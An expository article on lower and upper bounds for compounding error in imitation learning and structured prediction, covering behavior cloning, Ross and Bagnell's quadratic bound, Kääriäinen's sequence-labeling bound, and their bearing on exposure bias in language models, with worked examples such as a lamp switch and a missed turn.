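# Lower bounds on error accumulation in imitation learning and structured prediction, and what they mean for language models

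## Background: predicting a sequence one step at a time

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying the recorded decisions of someone who can already do it. It suits tasks such as driving, which people find easier to demonstrate than to write down as rules. The simplest method trains the program to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation, treating each decision separately. But once the program is in control, its own choices determine which situations it meets next, and one mistake can lead to a situation the demonstrator never faced, where another mistake is more likely. Since the mid-2000s, theorists have been working out how badly errors can accumulate in this way. People now use their results in arguments about large language models, which learn to write by predicting how a human text continues, one word or piece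 of a word at a time.

### A car that learns from its driver

At the end of the 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network, ALVINN, to steer a converted Chevy van from camera images. While a person drove, the network learned to match the person's steering at the moment of each image. About five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour was enough to train it.

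Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, pointed out a flaw in the plain version of this scheme. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training images include no examples of steering back from the edge. The network will sometimes stray when it drives alone, and it will have had no training in how to recover. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each image in software to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 meters to one side or up to 6 degrees off course, and calculated the steering that would correct each one. With that addition, ALVINN drove at up to 20 miles per hour. This method requires knowing the correct action in positions the driver never took. For a camera on a road, it can be calculated from geometry, but many tasks have no comparable way to find it.

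*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes what happens without such a remedy, using a car in a video game. A simple linear predictor learned well to map screen images to steering angles, and its error on held-out driving data was close to its training error. But the car still fell off the track three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra recorded driving fixed this.

### Two error rates

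The *expert* is the person, program or data source whose choices the learner is meant to copy. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each *state* (situation). The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in one run. A *rollout* is a run in which the learner acts on the results of its own earlier actions. *Behavior cloning*, the method in the video-game example, is supervised training on n recorded expert runs, with no further contact with the expert.

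*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) assigns every action in every state a *task cost* between 0 and 1, and defines J(π) as the expected total cost of following the policy π for T steps. In a driving task, the cost might be 1 for each step spent off the road, or 1 whenever the learner departs from what the expert would have done. The learner usually sees only the expert's actions, not the costs.

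What behavior cloning can drive down is the *per-step error rate*

ε = (1/T) Σₜ Pr[π(sₜ) ≠ π\*(sₜ)],

where π\* is the expert's policy and the states sₜ come from the expert's runs. What matters in use is the same average with the states drawn from the learner's own rollouts. These can be very different numbers, and held-out data cannot reveal the difference, because held-out data are also recordings of the expert. That is why Bagnell's predictor could pass its test and still leave the track.

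With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a learner whose mistakes had no effect on later steps would make Tε = 0.1 mistakes per run, or one every ten runs. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a worst-case bound of T²ε, which grows with the square of the horizon and here equals 10 mistakes per run. *Compounding error* is total error that grows faster with the horizon than the per-step rate alone would give. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes it in terms of distance, where the learner's runs may end up much further from the expert's than its errors on the demonstrations would suggest, typically by a factor that depends on T.

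### Labels and words as actions

These definitions also apply to tasks that don't involve a vehicle. *Structured prediction* is the task of producing an output with many interdependent parts, such as a grammatical label for every word of a sentence, a parse tree or a translation. In *Search-based Structured Prediction*, Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) produce the parts one at a time, predicting each from the input and the earlier predictions. They borrow the word "policy" for their classifier because its outputs affect its later inputs.

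Part-of-speech tagging illustrates this correspondence. In the version that *Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018) presents to students, the state is the previous word, its tag, and the current word, and the action is a tag for the current word. The expert always gives the correct tag. The loss is 1 for a wrong tag and 0 for a right one, so the total over a sentence is the *Hamming loss*, the number of wrong labels.

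In "The old man the boats", *old* is a noun and *man* is a verb. Suppose the tagger marks *old* as an adjective. Because nouns often follow adjectives, it then marks *man* as a noun, which is a second error. A test that supplied the correct previous tag at every position might have recorded only the first error. The next word, *the*, is a determiner whatever comes before it, so the tagger recovers. The first error has spread by only one word, for a Hamming loss of 2.

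*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) describes text generation in the same terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The action is the next token, which is appended to the text to form the next state. The language model is the policy, the source of the training text is the expert, and generating an answer is a rollout.

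In language modeling, *teacher forcing* means training a model to predict each token from the true earlier tokens instead of its own. Arora and colleagues show that this is behavior cloning with *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Their version subtracts the expert's own log loss, so a perfect copy of the expert scores zero. The subtracted term does not depend on the model, so training on either version leads to the same model. According to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the pretraining and supervised fine-tuning of large language models are mostly this kind of imitation.

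*Exposure bias* is the gap between training on true prefixes and generating from the model's own. A language model whose paragraph has drifted off its subject is working from input unlike its training data, as ALVINN was when its van drifted toward the edge of the road. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) presents exposure bias as a failure of generalization, because a model with enough capacity could match the training distribution under teacher forcing alone. That seems right for a model that reproduces the source's probabilities after every possible prefix, since generating from its own output would do no harm. The theorems concern models that fall short of this.

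Text differs from driving in two ways that affect which theorems apply. First, the effect of appending a token to a text is known, whereas the effect of turning a steering wheel may not be, and some of the bounds hold only when the effects of actions are unknown to the learner. Second, text has no single correct next token. Two samples from the same author will differ, so even a perfect copy of the expert would choose a different token much of the time, and the formula for ε above no longer makes sense. Theorists instead compare the expert's next-token probabilities with the model's. Arora and colleagues average the logarithm of the ratio between them. A common alternative is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the expert and the model assign to any set of tokens.

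### Reductions and their guarantees

Behavior cloning belongs to a family of methods called *learning reductions*. A reduction turns one kind of learning problem into a simpler kind, solves that with an ordinary learning algorithm, and translates the answers back. It comes with a guarantee about how error on the simpler problem carries over to the original.

The standard example in *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) is sorting items into k classes with k yes/no classifiers, one for each class. If the yes/no classifiers err at an average rate of ε, the combined classifier errs at a rate of at most (k − 1)ε. The factor k − 1 comes from cases where the classifier for the true class wrongly outputs "no" and all the others correctly output "no". The combined classifier then chooses among the k classes at random and is wrong with probability (k − 1)/k,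 although only one of the k yes/no answers was wrong. With ten classes and ε = 0.001, the error rate is at most 0.009.

Such a guarantee doesn't ensure that ε can be made small, and it becomes empty if the yes/no problems are noisy enough. Many reductions therefore track *regret* instead of error. Regret is the excess over the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve on the same problem. Behavior cloning reduces the problem of acting well for T steps to classifying single situations, and Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound is its counterpart to (k − 1)ε.

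A guarantee of this kind is an upper bound, meaning that regret r on the simple problems implies regret of at most f(r) on the original one. In a mid-2000s blog post, *Lower Bounds for Learning Reductions*, John Langford described the corresponding lower bound. For every reduction, there exists an original problem and a learning algorithm for the simple problems such that regret r on the simple problems implies regret of at least f(r) on the original. Langford saw "no coherent theory" of such bounds. For structured prediction, a partly worked-out result covered only reductions that use the structure to carry single bits, as when a tagger passes one yes/no label along to the next position. For reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, Langford was unsure whether a bound was provable at all. Kääriäinen's 2006 theorem on sequence labeling dates from the same period.

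### What "lower bound" can mean

Later papers use the phrase for claims of very different strength, and much confusion about compounding error comes from treating them as equivalent.

The weakest claim is that an inequality cannot be improved. If a policy with per-step error rate ε provably does at most T²ε worse than the expert, a *tightness example* consists of a problem and a policy with that error rate that does about T²ε worse. The example assumes the bad policy and doesn't show that any learning algorithm would produce it. For instance, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behavior cloning solves the problem in Ross and Bagnell's own tightness example perfectly after a single expert run.

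A stronger claim is that a particular algorithm fails even when every classifier it relies on is as good as possible. Beygelzimer and colleagues give an example for an algorithm that trains one yes/no classifier per class and combines their answers. Suppose an item belongs to class A with probability 0.48 and to B or C with probability 0.26 each. No class reaches one half, so the best answer for each class is "no". The combined classifier then has to guess at random and errs two times in three, while always choosing A would err only 52 percent of the time. The problem itself is easy, and estimating the class probabilities by regression instead of using yes/no answers removes the fault.

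An *information-theoretic lower bound* applies to every algorithm. For a fixed amount of data, say n expert runs, it establishes that any learner has some problem on which it does badly. The usual argument is that if the demonstrations never pass through a certain situation, no algorithm can work out from them what the expert would have done there. Until 2020, it was unclear whether quadratic growth was unavoidable for all algorithms or a weakness of behavior cloning, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021). A tightness example could not have settled the question, because it does not involve the number of demonstrations.

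Arora and colleagues use the term "lower bound" more loosely. They place the regret of a language model between Tε and T²ε and call Tε a lower bound, while explaining that it assumes no accumulation of error. Tε is therefore a baseline, and a policy's regret can fall below it. Suppose a learner errs with probability 0.001 at each step until its first mistake, which leads to a state so easy that it never errs again. Over 100 steps it makes 0.095 mistakes on average, slightly fewer than Tε = 0.1.

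Tightness examples, failures of one algorithm and information-theoretic bounds show only that a bad problem exists, and typical problems may be much easier. The basic version of quicksort, a common sorting method, takes time proportional to the square of the list's length on some lists, but programmers still use it because such lists are rare. To apply a lower bound to a real system, one has to show that the system's task shares whatever makes the constructed problem bad. In imitation learning, that depends largely on how long the effects of a mistake last. Bagnell recommends reading T in the quadratic bound as an effective horizon, which reflects how long those effects last, instead of the literal number of decisions. If each of the tagger's mistakes spoils at most one further label, as in the sentence about the boats, then a text of 100 words with ε = 0.001 will have at most about 0.2 wrong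 labels on average, while the T²ε bound is 10.

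## Kääriäinen's lower bound for sequence labeling

In the sentence about the boats, the word *the* put the tagger back on track after two wrong labels. In 2006, Matti Kääriäinen worked out how bad things can get when no such word ever arrives. There are sequences of yes/no labels on which a classifier that errs at rate ε, given the true previous label each time, makes an average of

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

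mistakes when it has to rely on its own previous label. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is about 4.7 mistakes per sequence, compared with 0.1 when someone supplies the true labels. Ross and colleagues cite the result, along with Ross and Bagnell's own example, to show that extra cost can grow with the square of T.

### The taggers it targets

Daumé and colleagues use the theorem to argue against maximum-entropy Markov models. These taggers work from left to right, choosing each label based on the input and the previous k labels. They use logistic regression, a standard classifier that outputs probabilities and is also called maximum entropy. Kääriäinen's theorem concerns the simplest case, with k = 1 and only two possible labels.

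Training such a tagger on true previous labels is teacher forcing applied to labels, and Daumé and colleagues write that it can make these models perform "nearly arbitrarily badly". They also mention similar taggers that other researchers built with a different kind of classifier, the support vector machine. The theorem applies to these taggers too, because it involves only the error rate.

### What survives of the talk

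Kääriäinen presented the result in a talk titled "Lower bounds for reductions" at the Atomic Learning Workshop, held at TTI-Chicago on March 24 and 25, 2006. The workshop was about building complex predictors out of many copies of a simple one. The talk also gave a lower bound for estimating probabilities with yes/no classifiers. Kääriäinen proved both bounds only for reductions of a restricted form. Some restriction is necessary because a contrived reduction can turn almost any learning problem into yes/no classification, and Kääriäinen knew of no natural way to exclude the contrived ones.

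An abstract of the talk survives. Daumé and colleagues and Ross and colleagues both cite the talk rather than a paper. Daumé and colleagues state the formula as a theorem (Theorem 5.1, or Theorem 3 in some copies), and Ross and colleagues give it in a footnote.

It also appears in the comments on John Langford's blog post *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?* Langford had written that errors in linked predictions can add up to O(εT²) and that Kääriäinen "convinced me this is not improvable". A reader asked for a proof, and Langford suggested that Kääriäinen might supply one. The next reply, presumably Kääriäinen's, gives the formula and a one-sentence description of the proof, which exhibits a learning problem on which one cannot do better.

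None of these three places describes the problem itself, so the lamp example below is a reconstruction. It produces exactly the same formula, but Kääriäinen's own construction may have been different.

### A lamp and its switch

Suppose a lamp has a push switch that toggles it on and off. At each of T steps, a program receives a photograph of the switch and has to label the lamp "on" or "off". The photograph shows whether someone is pressing the switch, but it doesn't show the lamp. The program is given the lamp's state at the start. After that, the right label depends on the previous state and on whether someone pressed the switch.

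Suppose the program misreads one photograph in a thousand, at random and regardless of the lamp's state. If someone tells it the true previous state at every step, it gives a wrong label exactly when it misreads the photograph, so ε = 0.001.

Now let it work from its own previous label. If that label was right, the new one will be wrong only if the program misreads the photograph. If the previous label was wrong, a correct reading keeps the program wrong, and a misreading puts it right by accident. Writing pₜ for the probability of a wrong label at step t, with p₀ = 0,

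pₜ = (1 − pₜ₋₁)ε + pₜ₋₁(1 − ε) = ε + (1 − 2ε)pₜ₋₁.

Subtracting both sides from one half gives

1/2 − pₜ = (1 − 2ε)(1/2 − pₜ₋₁).

The gap between pₜ and one half therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε at every step. It starts at one half, so

pₜ = (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ)/2.

The expected number of wrong labels is the sum of pₜ from t = 1 to T. The powers of 1 − 2ε form a geometric series, and adding them up gives

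T/2 − ((1 − 2ε) − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε),

which is the form in the blog reply. Taking the 2ε out of the numerator adds 2ε/(4ε) = 1/2 and gives the version that Daumé and colleagues print.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the chance of a wrong label rises from 0.001 at the first step to 0.091 at the last, and the expected number of wrong labels is 4.7. With ε = 0.01, the expected number is 28.7, compared with 1 when the program receives the true labels.

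Few individual runs have error counts close to these averages. At ε = 0.001, in about 90 percent of runs, the program reads all 100 photographs correctly and so gets every label right. In the other runs, it gets about 50 labels wrong on average.

The same formula applies to a different lamp, one whose switch nobody touches and whose loose connection flips its state with probability ε at each step. The photographs carry no information. If the program is given the true previous state, its best prediction is "no change", which is wrong with probability ε. Without that state, it can only keep repeating the starting state, and it is wrong at step t whenever the number of flips so far is odd, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ)/2.

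The two lamps differ in whether better training would help. A program that misreads switches could learn to read them better, and if it read them perfectly, it would make no mistakes over any horizon. With the loose connection, the program is already the best possible predictor, so its regret is zero and neither more data nor a different training method would make its labels more accurate. The test with true labels is too easy because it reveals every flip one step later. The blog reply's remark that one cannot do better fits the loose connection more directly. If Kääriäinen's problem was of that kind, the theorem shows how misleading an error rate measured on true labels can be, but not that training on true labels caused the harm.

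### From quadratic growth to guessing

As long as εT is small, the total is close to εT²/2. Langford explains in the comments that one factor of T comes from the T predictions to get wrong, and the other from the fact that an error can spread down the entire sequence. The factor of one half arises because a misreading is as likely to occur late as early, so on average it makes about half the labels wrong. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, there are 0.1 misreadings per sequence on average, and each makes about 50 labels wrong. This gives an estimate of 5 wrong labels, slightly above the exact 4.7.

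This estimate is too high for longer sequences, where a second misreading often cancels the first. The blog reply also points out that growth like εT² cannot continue indefinitely, since a sequence of T labels has at most T wrong ones. As T increases, pₜ approaches one half, which is no better than guessing at random, and the total approaches T/2 − 1/(4ε) + 1/2. The growth changes from quadratic to linear at around T = 1/(2ε), which is 500 steps when ε = 0.001. At that error rate, the program gets 4.7 percent of the labels wrong over 100 steps, 28 percent over 1,000 steps and 47.5 percent over 10,000.

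The limit of one half applies only to problems with two labels. With many possible labels, a second error would rarely restore the correct one, so nearly every label in a long enough sequence would be wrong. Over 100 steps, having many labels instead of two raises the expected number of wrong labels only from 4.7 to 4.9 at ε = 0.001, but from 28.7 to about 37 at ε = 0.01.

Daumé and colleagues give the formula correctly but add that it is approximately T/2 "for small ε or large T". The approximation holds for large T with ε fixed, but not for small ε with T fixed. For T = 100, reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.00001 lowers the total from 4.7 to 0.05, whereas T/2 is 50. A tagger with a very small error rate on true labels therefore stays reliable on sequences much shorter than 1/(2ε), although the approximation implies that it is reduced to guessing on sequences of any length.

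The footnote by Ross and colleagues correctly describes the behavior for small ε. The total error is at most T²ε and, when ε is small, stays within a constant factor of that bound. For long sequences the factor is about one half, so Kääriäinen's example shows that the error can grow quadratically, but only to about half the bound.

### What the example needs

According to the blog reply, the bound applies to any reduction that must predict each label using only the current input and the predicted previous label. This makes it more general than a tightness example about one bad classifier. But the bound does not involve the number of training sequences, n, so it can't be used to determine how much data a learner needs.

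The restriction to a single predicted label matters because a program given all the switch photographs at once could count the presses and determine the lamp's state. Langford's post starts from this alternative, in which a separate classifier is trained for each position and given the whole input. If the classifiers' average error rate is ε, the expected number of wrong labels is exactly Tε, because no prediction depends on another.

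A low ε is hard to achieve when each classifier has so much input to handle. One commenter, whom others address as Hal (presumably Daumé), gives an example in which every sequence contains either the symbol A1 or the symbol A2, and all its labels must carry the matching number. A chain of predictions only has to pass the number along, whereas a classifier for a single position has to learn combinations such as "this symbol is C, and there is an A1 somewhere in the sequence". Someone later replies that some learning algorithms can handle that many combinations. The commenters don't mention that if nothing at a given position indicates the right number, a chain that once slips from 1 to 2 will keep writing 2. Its errors therefore last longest where the local input doesn't indicate the label, which is also where a chain is most useful.

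In the same comments, Sam Roweis recommended training to maximize the probability of each correct label given the whole input, instead of the probability that the entire sequence is correct. Someone replied that this is useful in practice but does not avoid the lower bound in general.

Another commenter suggests passing along a probability for each possible previous label instead of a single guess. If the probabilities are correct, this gives the best available predictions. The reply is that the probabilities in such models are nearly always somewhat wrong, and these errors can accumulate too. In the example of the lamp with the switch, passing a probability would not help, since the likelier state is always the one the program's readings imply. It would help if some photographs showed the lamp unclearly, because the program could then weigh what they show against its earlier estimate.

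Even occasional evidence about the lamp itself changes the growth completely. Suppose that with probability r a photograph shows the lamp clearly, and the program then labels it correctly whatever its previous label was. Let it misread the other photographs just often enough to keep the error rate on true labels at ε. The recursion becomes

pₜ = ε + (1 − r − 2ε)pₜ₋₁,

and pₜ now levels off at ε/(r + 2ε) instead of one half. When r is much larger than ε, a mistake lasts about 1/r steps, and the total over a long sequence is about Tε/r, which grows in proportion to T. With ε = 0.001, the expected numbers of wrong labels are as follows.

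| Chance that a photograph shows the lamp | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the original example) | 4.7 | 284 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 | 76 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.89 | 9.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| True previous label supplied at every step | 0.1 | 1 |

A clear view once in 100 steps hardly helps in a 100-step sequence, because the sequence is likely to end before a mistake gets corrected. In a 1,000-step sequence, it removes nearly three quarters of the wrong labels. Bagnell recommends using 1/r, the effective horizon, in place of T.

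The arithmetic is the same if some photographs show a timer resetting the lamp to "off" instead of showing the lamp itself. The previous state then no longer matters, so a mistake about it doesn't matter either. One commenter says such errors "wash out", and cites an algorithm by Boyen and Koller for tracking a hidden state approximately. Its error bound depends on how quickly the past states of the hidden process stop affecting its current state.

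Ross and colleagues tested a labeling task with plenty of local evidence, reading handwritten words one letter at a time. The data contained about 6,600 words and 52,000 letters. For each letter, the classifier received 128 image pixels and 26 features that encoded its previous guess. Using the image alone, it identified 82 percent of letters correctly. When it was trained with the true previous letter as an extra input, and then used its own previous guess when reading, accuracy rose to 83.6 percent. Linking the labels therefore still helped despite the mismatch between training and use, which could have cancelled out the benefit in a problem like Kääriäinen's.

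A method that also trained on the classifier's own guesses reached 85.5 percent. If the whole improvement came from removing the mismatch, the mismatch had been causing about 2 errors in every 100 letters. The words were also short, averaging eight letters according to Daumé and colleagues, so an error could affect only a few later letters even where the handwriting was hard to read.

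## Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound and the example that attains it

In the handwriting test, an error could affect only the few letters left in a word. Ross and Bagnell's theorem allows for much worse, because the learner may pay the maximum cost at every step from its first mistake to the end of the run. For a learner π with a per-step error rate of ε, and costs between 0 and 1 per step,

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

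The bound holds for any task with costs in that range. In the running example, with T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10 out of a possible 100.

The total cost of a run is at most T, so Rajaraman and colleagues write the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, up to a constant factor. Once ε reaches 1/T, the theorem gives no tighter limit than that maximum. At an error rate of 0.001, this happens at 1,000 steps. The theorem guarantees an extra cost of at most 1 per run only if ε is at most 1/T², which is 0.0001 for 100 steps. Each doubling of the horizon divides the permitted error rate by four. According to Foster, Block and Misra's *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, the belief that behavior cloning depends this badly on the horizon motivated various algorithms that keep learning online.

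### The proof

The quadratic bound holds because at most a fraction Tε of runs contain a mistake, and a run with a mistake has a total cost at most T higher than the expert's. The average excess cost is therefore at most T²ε. Syed and Schapire used the same argument at about the same time for a similar result in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*.

A longer version shows which mistakes matter most. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner differs from the expert at step t, in the situations the expert visits at that step. These rates average to ε over the T steps, so they add up to Tε.

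Suppose the learner and the expert start in the same situation and have the same luck in everything outside their control. Their runs are identical until the learner first chooses a different action. Its first mistake therefore happens in a situation that the expert also reached, and the chance that it happens at step i is at most εᵢ. The chance that the learner has made any mistake by the end of step t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ.

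If it has made none, it pays the same at step t as the expert does. Otherwise it pays at most 1 more. Its expected extra cost at step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, and adding up all the steps gives

J(π) − J(π\*) ≤ Σₜ (ε₁ + … + εₜ) = Σᵢ (T − i + 1)εᵢ ≤ T · Tε.

The middle expression multiplies each error rate by the number of steps left in the run. In a run of 100 steps, a mistake can add 100 to the total loss if it comes at step 1, but only 1 if it comes at step 100. The last inequality treats every mistake as if it came at step 1.

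In a proof for students, Sokolov assumes that all the εᵢ are equal. The middle expression is then T(T + 1)ε/2, or 5.05 in the running example, so the final T²ε is nearly twice as large as it needs to be. A learner reaches T²ε only if it makes all its mistakes at the start.

### A missed turn

Ross and Bagnell's example has three states and two actions. It can be described as a 100-step drive in which the states are a junction, the correct road and the wrong road, and the actions are "turn" and "go straight". The expert turns at the junction onto the correct road, then goes straight for the other 99 steps. A driver who goes straight at the junction ends up on the wrong road, where the expert would turn. The cost is 1 for each step at which the driver doesn't do what the expert would have done in that state.

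| Situation | Expert | Learner | Share of the expert's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Turn | Turn with probability 0.9, otherwise go straight | 1 in 100 |
| Right road | Go straight | Go straight | 99 in 100 |
| Wrong road | Turn | Go straight | None |

The learner errs with probability εT = 0.1 at the junction and never on the right road. Since the junction is one step in 100, the learner's error rate on the expert's situations is ε = 0.1/100 = 0.001. The learner also makes the wrong choice every time on the wrong road, but this adds nothing to ε because the expert never goes there.

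The learner drives perfectly in nine runs out of ten, but in the other it misses the turn and keeps going straight, incurring a cost of 1 at each of the 100 steps. The expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals T²ε. The construction works for any T and ε with εT at most 1, because εT is the probability of missing the turn.

Going straight on the wrong road is a natural mistake for a learner whose recordings show the expert going straight 99 times out of 100. The choice at the junction doesn't have to be random either, since the figures would be the same if runs began at many different junctions and the learner always misjudged the same tenth of them.

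Ross and colleagues give the learner's cost in the original example as

(1 − εT)J(π\*) + T²ε.

The first term covers the runs that match the expert's, and the second covers the failures, each of which costs T. In the drive, J(π\*) is zero, so the formula reduces to T²ε. If the expert's runs cost 20, the learner's would cost 0.9 × 20 + 10 = 28 on average, or 8 more. The example therefore attains the bound exactly only when the expert's cost is zero.

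Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) describe the same three states in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, but a footnote gives the learner's probability of going straight on the right road as εT instead of 1. This must be a misprint, since such a learner would differ from the expert at about 89 percent of the expert's steps.

They also ran behavior cloning on the problem 500 times, with horizons of up to 500 steps and with 1, 5 or 10 demonstrations. It did well on average, but some trials had a very high cost, especially with few demonstrations. But their version of behavior cloning picks a policy at random, favoring those that fit the data better. After one demonstration, the policy it picks still misses the turn with an average probability of one third. A learner that repeated the recorded action would never miss it, so Rajaraman and colleagues could say that behavior cloning solves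 this problem after one demonstration. The experiment confirms that a wrong first step can lead to a high cost, but it gives little idea of how often ordinary behavior cloning would take one.

### Four learners with the same error rate

Three cases with ε = 0.001 are milder than the missed turn. In the mildest, mistakes have no effect on later steps. In Kääriäinen's chain, a mistake persists until another one cancels it. In the third, the learner has probability ε of failing at each step and incurs a loss of 1 per step from its first failure onward. Its chance of having failed by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, and summing this over 100 steps gives an expected total loss of 4.9.

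| Learner | Runs with a mistake, T = 100 | Average extra cost of such a run | Expected extra cost, T = 100 | Expected extra cost, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do not spread | 9.5% | 1.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Kääriäinen's chain | 9.5% | 50 | 4.7 | 284 |
| Permanent failure at a constant rate | 9.5% | 51 | 4.9 | 368 |
| Failure only at the start | 10% | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

At T = 100, about one run in ten goes wrong in every row, but the rows differ in the cost of a run that goes wrong. Making failures permanent raises the expected cost from 0.1 to 4.9, a factor of almost 50. Moving them all to the first step only doubles it. How long mistakes last is therefore much more important than when they happen for judging whether a real task is near the bound.

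In the 1,000-step column, the learner in the last row always fails at the first step, although its error rate on the expert's recordings is still one in a thousand.

### If the learner can recover

Rajaraman and colleagues attribute the quadratic growth to an inability to recover from a mistake. In the missed-turn example, the learner can't recover, but an expert who took over on the wrong road would act correctly at once and incur no further cost. *Recoverability* is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards, and here it is only 1. Behavior cloning still costs 10 more than the expert because the recordings contain nothing about the wrong road. A learner that has never seen how to recover can therefore do badly even when an expert could recover easily. Methods that ask the expert for advice during training can provide the missing examples.

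Recordings that already include some recoveries can help too. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, consider an expert who occasionally visits every situation the learner gets into. Suppose the learner visits no situation more than C times as often as the expert does. Its error rate on its own runs is then at most Cε. If each error adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the total extra cost is at most

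min(TCuε, T²ε).

With C = 10 and u = 1, the bound falls from 10 to 1. This improvement does not apply to the missed turn, because the expert is never on the wrong road and so no finite C exists. If the expert spent 1 percent of the recorded steps there, a learner that always went straight on that road would have an error rate of at least 0.01. That is ten times the rate in the example, and an ordinary test on held-out recordings could reveal it.

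Brantley and colleagues get a similar benefit without such recordings by letting the learner practice. They train several policies on the same demonstrations and penalize the learner for going where these policies disagree, as they tend to in situations the expert never visited. On the three-state problem, this kept the cost low and nearly constant as the horizon grew, even with one demonstration. The method needs no further help from the expert, but it requires a simulator or a real environment where failures are acceptable.

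### If errors fall in particular places

The theorem uses only the average error rate across steps, which can hide a dangerous concentration of errors at one step. Measuring the error separately at each step would reveal the missed turn as an error rate of 10 percent at step 1 and zero afterwards.

Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car that receives its previous action as an input. A human driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly. If the driver switches between accelerating and braking once in 1,000 steps on average, a learner that always repeats the last action has an error rate of 0.001 when predicting the driver's actions, but it never switches when it controls the car.

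If the switches come at random, this case behaves like the lamp with the loose connection, and the learner is wrong at about 4.7 steps in 100. The photographs could not show the lamp's state, but the car's camera records the traffic lights and the learner has come to ignore them. Its error rate is the same at every step number, so measuring by step would show nothing unusual. To find the problem, one would have to measure its errors separately at the moments when the driver changed action.

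### If failure costs less than the maximum

The proof assumes a cost of 1 for every step after the first mistake. If the cost of each of those steps exceeds the expert's by at most 0.1, the same argument gives a bound of T²ε/10, which is 1 in the running example and still grows quadratically in T.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) applies similar reasoning to tasks that have no fixed end, where each step's cost counts γ times as much as the one before and γ is slightly less than 1. Here ε is the average total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, instead of the rate of wrong actions. This difference can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ) in its effect on the situations and actions that occur. Adding up the weighted costs contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the extra cost is at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and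 ε = 0.001, this bound is 10, the same as for a fixed horizon of 100.

### If the expert's choices vary

Ross and Bagnell assume a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary, even a perfect copy can disagree with the expert's recorded actions, as it would with text.

Syed and Schapire drop the assumption and still use the rate of disagreement, but their bound is considerably weaker. Their learner always takes the same action in a given situation at a given step, and disagrees with the expert's choice with probability at most ε at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the learner earns at most 2√ε·T² less than the expert. The square root comes from splitting the situations into two groups. In one, the expert takes the learner's action with probability at least 1 − δ. The other makes up at most a fraction ε/δ of the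 situations the expert encounters. The loss is therefore at most (δ + ε/δ)T², and this bound is smallest when δ = √ε.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, their bound is 632, which is useless when the total reward of a run is at most 100. Even at ε = 0.00001 it is 63, compared with 0.1 for a deterministic expert. If the expert is nearly optimal, Syed and Schapire prove a second bound, 4εT³ plus the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible policy. For an optimal expert, this gives 40 at ε = 0.00001. It is smaller than the first bound whenever either is below T, but it grows with the cube of the horizon.

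Comparing probabilities instead of single choices avoids this problem. Brantley and colleagues state the T²ε theorem with ε as the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities. This version is much more relevant to text than the original. The proof above still works if the learner's and the expert's draws are coordinated to differ as rarely as possible, because the probability that they differ at a step is then exactly the total variation distance. This distance is hard to measure because a recording contains the action the expert chose but not the probabilities of the others.

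### If near misses count as nearly right

Two steering angles are almost never exactly equal, so if every difference counted as a full error, ε would be close to 1 even for an excellent learner. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a bound that uses the distance between the learner's and expert's actions. It requires the system to be stable, so that small disturbances do not keep growing, and the learner's action probabilities to change smoothly from one situation to the next. The extra cost is then at most a constant times T times the sum of the average distances at each step.

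This bound and Ross and Bagnell's T²ε both grow with T² when written in terms of the average error per step. The paper describes this bound as linear in the horizon, but it is T multiplied by a sum that itself has T terms. Ross and Bagnell's bound is also T multiplied by a sum, the Tε mistakes expected on the expert's situations.

### If more training can reduce the error

The theorem takes ε as given. If the learner can represent the expert's policy and has enough data, it can drive ε toward zero, and the bound shrinks with it. Spencer and colleagues found this to be true on common imitation learning benchmarks. With no restriction on the kind of policy, plain behavior cloning gave excellent results, which surprised them given the earlier literature. They concluded that these benchmarks were too easy to show the compounding errors that occur with real vehicles, where some error often remains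 however much data the learner has.

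## How asking the expert during training reduces error growth

When more recordings do not help, the alternative is to let the learner act during training, ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and train the learner on the answers.

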